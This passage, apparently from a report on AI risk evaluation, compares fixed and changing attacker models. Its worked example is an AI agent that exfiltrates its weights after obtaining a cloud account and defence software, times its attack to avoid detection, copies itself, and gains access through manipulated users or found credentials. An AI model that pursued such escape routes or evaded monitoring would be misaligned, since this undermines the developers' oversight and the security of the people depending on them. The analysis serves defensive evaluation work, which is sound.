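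Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe one way gains could pass between systems. A deployed model might weaken a company's safety infrastructure, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model might exploit the weakness. The first model would not need to be capable of the final harm itself. An evaluator who tested each model separately, with the defences at full strength, would miss the connection.

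Some researchers have concluded that safety arguments should no longer rely mainly on a system's inability to cause harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts Google DeepMind's argument to rely mainly on control, meaning safeguards that would stop the system even if it were capable of harm. According to the paper, many of the remaining objections would defeat an argument based on inability alone, and there is a strong case for removing the inability part altogether.

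Developers still rely partly on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it cannot cause severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines "critical capability levels" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. Google in effect makes an inability argument, since it treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of these levels, nor any of the lower levels it tracks for some risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers argue that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This argument may rely heavily on limited capability at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to include access restrictions, monitoring, and evidence about how the system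 tends to behave. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise includes both tests against capability levels and a broader assessment of loss-of-control risk.

### An example with two optional steps

A sound test can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an AI agent works inside a company, and the harm in question is that it copies its weights past the company's network defences. In testing, the agent gets past these defences 1 per cent of the time.

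Before trying to get past the defences, the agent can try to obtain a cloud account with a computing budget, which it manages 30 per cent of the time, and a copy of the defence software, which it manages 50 per cent of the time. Neither is necessary, and success at one does not affect the other. With both, the agent can run the software on its own machines and rehearse, which raises its chance of getting past the real defences from 1 per cent to 40 per cent. With only one, it cannot rehearse, so its chance stays at 1 per cent.

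The fixed-attacker model lists only the required step and gives 1 per cent. In the changing model, the agent obtains both gains with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so its overall chance of success is

0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0685, or 6.85 per cent.

If the company's limit for this risk is 2 per cent, the agent passes under the fixed model and fails under the changing one. Testing the final step more often would not help, because the 1 per cent is already correct for an unprepared agent.

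This calculation assumes that preparation carries no risk. Suppose instead that each preparatory step carries a chance q that the company notices and stops the agent for good. The agent must avoid this twice, so its chance of success becomes (1 − q)² × 6.85 per cent, or about 4.4 per cent if q is 20 per cent. If q is above about 62 per cent, the agent would do better to attempt the final step immediately. At 70 per cent, an agent that prepared anyway would succeed only 0.6 per cent of the time, less than the fixed model predicts.

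A more careful agent would avoid some pointless risk by trying for the software only after obtaining the account, since the software is useless without it. With q at 20 per cent, this agent's chance of success is about 4.5 per cent, and preparation helps until q reaches about 65 per cent. These small differences suggest that how likely the company is to catch the agent matters more here than how well the agent plans.

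### When the fixed model is sound

The fixed model is exact if no capability-raising step is feasible from the start and nothing makes the attacker less capable. The attacker's capability is then c₀ at every step, so pᵢ(cᵢ₋₁) equals pᵢ(c₀). In the example, making it impossible to obtain a cloud account would be enough, because the software alone does not help. If each gain helped by itself, the company would have to rule out both.

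Few steps are completely impossible, so it is useful to know how large the error could be. Let p₀ be the unprepared agent's chance of success, p₁ the prepared agent's chance, and r the chance that the agent becomes prepared. If preparation carries no risk, the overall chance is

P = p₀ + r × (p₁ − p₀)

The fixed model gives p₀, so its error is r × (p₁ − p₀). The error is small if the attacker's gains are hard to get or make little difference. In the example, it is 0.15 × 0.39, or 5.85 percentage points. To keep the total probability below the company's limit of 2 per cent, r would have to be less than about 2.6 per cent.

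An evaluator who does not know r can still find limits for the answer. Suppose the chance of success at each step never falls as capability rises. Testing at starting capability then gives a lower bound, and testing at reachable capability, with everything the agent could realistically obtain, gives an upper bound. For an attack with several required steps, the bounds are

p₁(c₀) × p₂(c₀) × … × pₙ(c₀) ≤ P ≤ p₁(c*) × p₂(c*) × … × pₙ(c*)

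where c* is the reachable capability. In the example, they are 1 and 40 per cent. If the upper bound is below the limit, the evaluator can accept the system without knowing how likely any of the gains are. If the lower bound is above the limit, the evaluator can reject it just as quickly.

The lower bound also requires that the attacker never drop below its starting capability and not take risks during preparation that make success less likely. The upper bound can fail if a gain makes a later step harder, for example if extra copies make an agent easier to notice. The evaluator would then have to test both small and large numbers of copies. If some gains exclude others, monotonicity does not hold and there may be no single highest capability. Testing with all the gains at once can still give an upper bound, but the attacker might never be able to reach that bound.

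### Rewriting a changing model as a larger tree

A finite model of a changing attacker can always become a larger tree, provided that the values in the tree depend on what has happened earlier. Murray and colleagues describe event trees, which start from an initial event and map out the sequences that could follow. An event tree for the example has four branches:

| Cloud account | Defence software | Chance of reaching this branch | Chance of success there | Contribution |
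|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| No | Yes | 35% | 1% | 0.35% |
| No | No | 35% | 1% | 0.35% |
| Total | | 100% | | 6.85% |

Because the agent can follow only one branch, the analyst adds the contributions instead of using the OR rule from ordinary attack trees. Three of the four branches include a failed step, which an ordinary attack tree could not record.

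The choice between a tree and a state-based model is partly one of convenience. If an attack has ten optional steps that can each succeed or fail, the tree has 1,024 branches. If the agent improves its chances only by completing all ten, a state-based model can combine these branches into two states, prepared and unprepared, before the final step. A loop without a fixed end, such as an agent that keeps copying itself, would need an infinite tree unless the analyst limited the number of steps.

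A model called a tree may or may not hold the attacker's capability fixed. An evaluator can check whether the final step has the same value on every branch. If it does, the evaluator can ask whether anyone tested that step after the earlier ones had succeeded.

### Giving the system the gains in the test

An evaluator can find the upper bound by giving the agent the cloud account and the software, then testing only the final step. A full run, in which the agent must first obtain both itself, succeeds 6.85 per cent of the time, so the evaluator needs 43 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. If the agent starts with the account and software, six runs are enough for the same chance.

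Google similarly tests models with the supporting software and extra computing it expects real systems to have. In the study of hacking agents described earlier, Wei and colleagues recommend assessing how far an attacker could improve an agent within a fixed computing budget. They distinguish computing used during a task, which mainly helps with that task, from computing used beforehand to improve the agent, which generally helps with other tasks too. An evaluator could use the same distinction to decide which gains to include in a test.

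The main objection is that the upper bound may be too high to rule anything out. An agent with the administrator's password will get into the server, but the evaluator learns little from this about an agent that has no realistic way to obtain the password. In the example, the prepared agent's 40 per cent is far above the company's limit, but many useful agents would also have results far above it if given enough access and time. Fixing a budget makes the test more informative, because the evaluator can then say what the agent could do with, say, $1,000 and eight hours of computing. But someone has to justify the budget, and an agent that can steal computing power may exceed it.

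Testing an agent with only one gain at a time can make it seem safer than it is. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) discusses cases in which two capabilities together produce a third that neither produces alone. The example is one of these cases. An evaluator who tested the agent with only the account, and then with only the software, would get 1 per cent both times. Murray and colleagues also note that a capability may cause little concern until it is combined with another capability or with new access.

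An evaluator can give an agent a password more easily than it can give the agent skill. To test what an agent could do after improving itself, the evaluator would have to improve it first, perhaps by training it on the dangerous task. This could create a more dangerous system than the one under test. The agent might also find a better training method than the evaluator did, so the test result would not be a guaranteed upper bound on what the agent could do.

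### Showing that the first gain is out of reach

The evaluator could instead try to show that the agent cannot begin to improve. The practical advantage is that the first capability-raising step starts from the system as deployed, the only state certain to exist. In the example, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining the software, so the overall chance of success stays below 2 per cent if the chance of obtaining the account is below about 5 per cent. If the agent failed to obtain the account in all of 57 independent trials, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of obtaining it is below that level.

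The company can also make the first gain harder to get. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends restricting a system's affordances, such as access to email or cloud accounts. A system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate computing power to itself or raise its own privileges. Without that access, it can't use any skill it has with cloud services. Removing access is usually easier than removing a skill.

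But the evaluator has to find every first gain in capability that could matter, and a list of these gains can be incomplete, just as a list of paths to the harm can. For example, the agent might use a colleague's computer instead of a cloud account. It may also be able to try again. If it has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining an account each week and the company does not notice its attempts, its chance of having one after ten weeks is about 40 per cent.

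An agent might also gain access through someone else's actions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. In the Anthropic incidents, the agents had internet access because of a configuration mistake, and in the OpenAI incident, agents found credentials that others had posted. Testing whether an agent can obtain access by itself does not cover these cases.

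Restrictions also limit the useful work an agent can do. If a company wants an agent to manage cloud accounts as part of its job, the agent has the first gain from the beginning. The evaluator should then count that gain as part of the agent's starting capability and look for the next one.

### Testing again at intervals

Capability also changes after deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployed system may acquire new tools or responsibilities, which makes earlier findings incomplete. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, and promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed.

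Google uses "alert thresholds" meant to warn when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. These thresholds provide a safety margin for models that improve gradually between assessments. They would give little warning in the example, where the agent's chance of success stays at 1 per cent after the first gain and jumps to 40 per cent after the second.

Retesting is well suited to changes from outside, such as a new version of a model, because the developer knows when they happen. A calendar is less suitable for an agent that gains capability during its work. Suppose the agent can try for the account and the software once a week each, keeps whatever it obtains, and goes unnoticed. Its chance of success at the final step depends on when it makes the attempt:

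| Weeks of preparation | Chance that it has both gains | Chance of success at the final step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 15% | 6.85% |
| 2 | 38% | 16% |
| 4 | 71% | 29% |
| 12 | 99% | 39% |

By the time of a three-monthly test, almost all of the increase has happened. The test will also miss it if the evaluator uses a fresh copy of the model. The result will still be 1 per cent, because the account and the software belong to the deployed agent and have not changed the model's weights. To detect the gains, the evaluator would have to test the agent with the memory, files, accounts and credentials it has by then, or check the company's records for them.

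A better approach is to link tests to events. *All Science Papers*, a page of summaries from Apollo Research, which studies AI deception, recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's available affordances. In the example, a request for a cloud account would trigger a new test before anyone approved it. This catches gains that pass through an approval process, including those the agent requests, but not credentials it finds or steals. For those, the company needs monitoring that can stop the agent quickly, and the safety case then relies on control as well as inability.

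### What a changing model adds

A changing model can show which defences are worth strengthening. In the example, suppose the company can afford only one of these measures, each of which halves a different chance of success:

| Measure | Fixed model | Changing model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 6.85% |
| Halve the chance of obtaining the cloud account | 1% | 3.9% |
| Halve the unprepared agent's chance at the final step | 0.5% | 6.4% |
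| Halve the prepared agent's chance at the final step | 1% | 3.9% |

In the fixed model, halving the unprepared agent's chance of success at the final step is the only measure that has any effect. In the changing model, that measure is the least useful of the three, and protecting cloud accounts cuts the risk almost in half, even though the agent does not need an account to reach its goal.

Timing can matter as much as the choice of defence. Suppose the agent from the earlier example still tries for both gains every week, but the company now has a 20 per cent chance each week of stopping it for good. Waiting gives the agent more time to prepare but also more time to get caught. If it has to choose the date of its attack in advance, its best choice is after three weeks, when its chance of success is about 12 per cent. If it can attack as soon as it has both gains, its chance of success is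 about 20 per cent. A security review in the first week would therefore be much more useful than the same review after two months. In a fixed-attacker model with the same monitoring, waiting would only reduce the agent's chance of success.

When an attacker's gains produce further gains, an evaluator can use a dynamic model to tell whether the attacker is above its growth threshold and to estimate how quickly defenders would have to remove its copies to make it shrink. The evaluator cannot work out that removal rate from a single estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds.

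All these results depend on measured numbers. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, which makes any risk model hard to check, and they do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects. Suppose experts can say only that the agent has a 2 to 30 per cent chance of obtaining both gains, and that a prepared agent would succeed between 5 and 80 per cent of the time. If an unprepared agent still succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the overall chance of success would be between about 1.1 and 25 per cent. An evaluator who picked one number from this range would be guessing, and the more detailed model could make the guess look better supported than it is.

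The evaluator can still use the model to decide what to measure. Testing the prepared agent requires only the account, the software and repeated runs. If that agent succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the overall chance would be at least 2.6 per cent, and the evaluator could conclude that the risk exceeded the company's limit without knowing exactly how easy the gains were to obtain. If it succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, the overall chance would be between 1.1 and 2.2 per cent, and the evaluator would need a better estimate of how often the agent obtains both gains.
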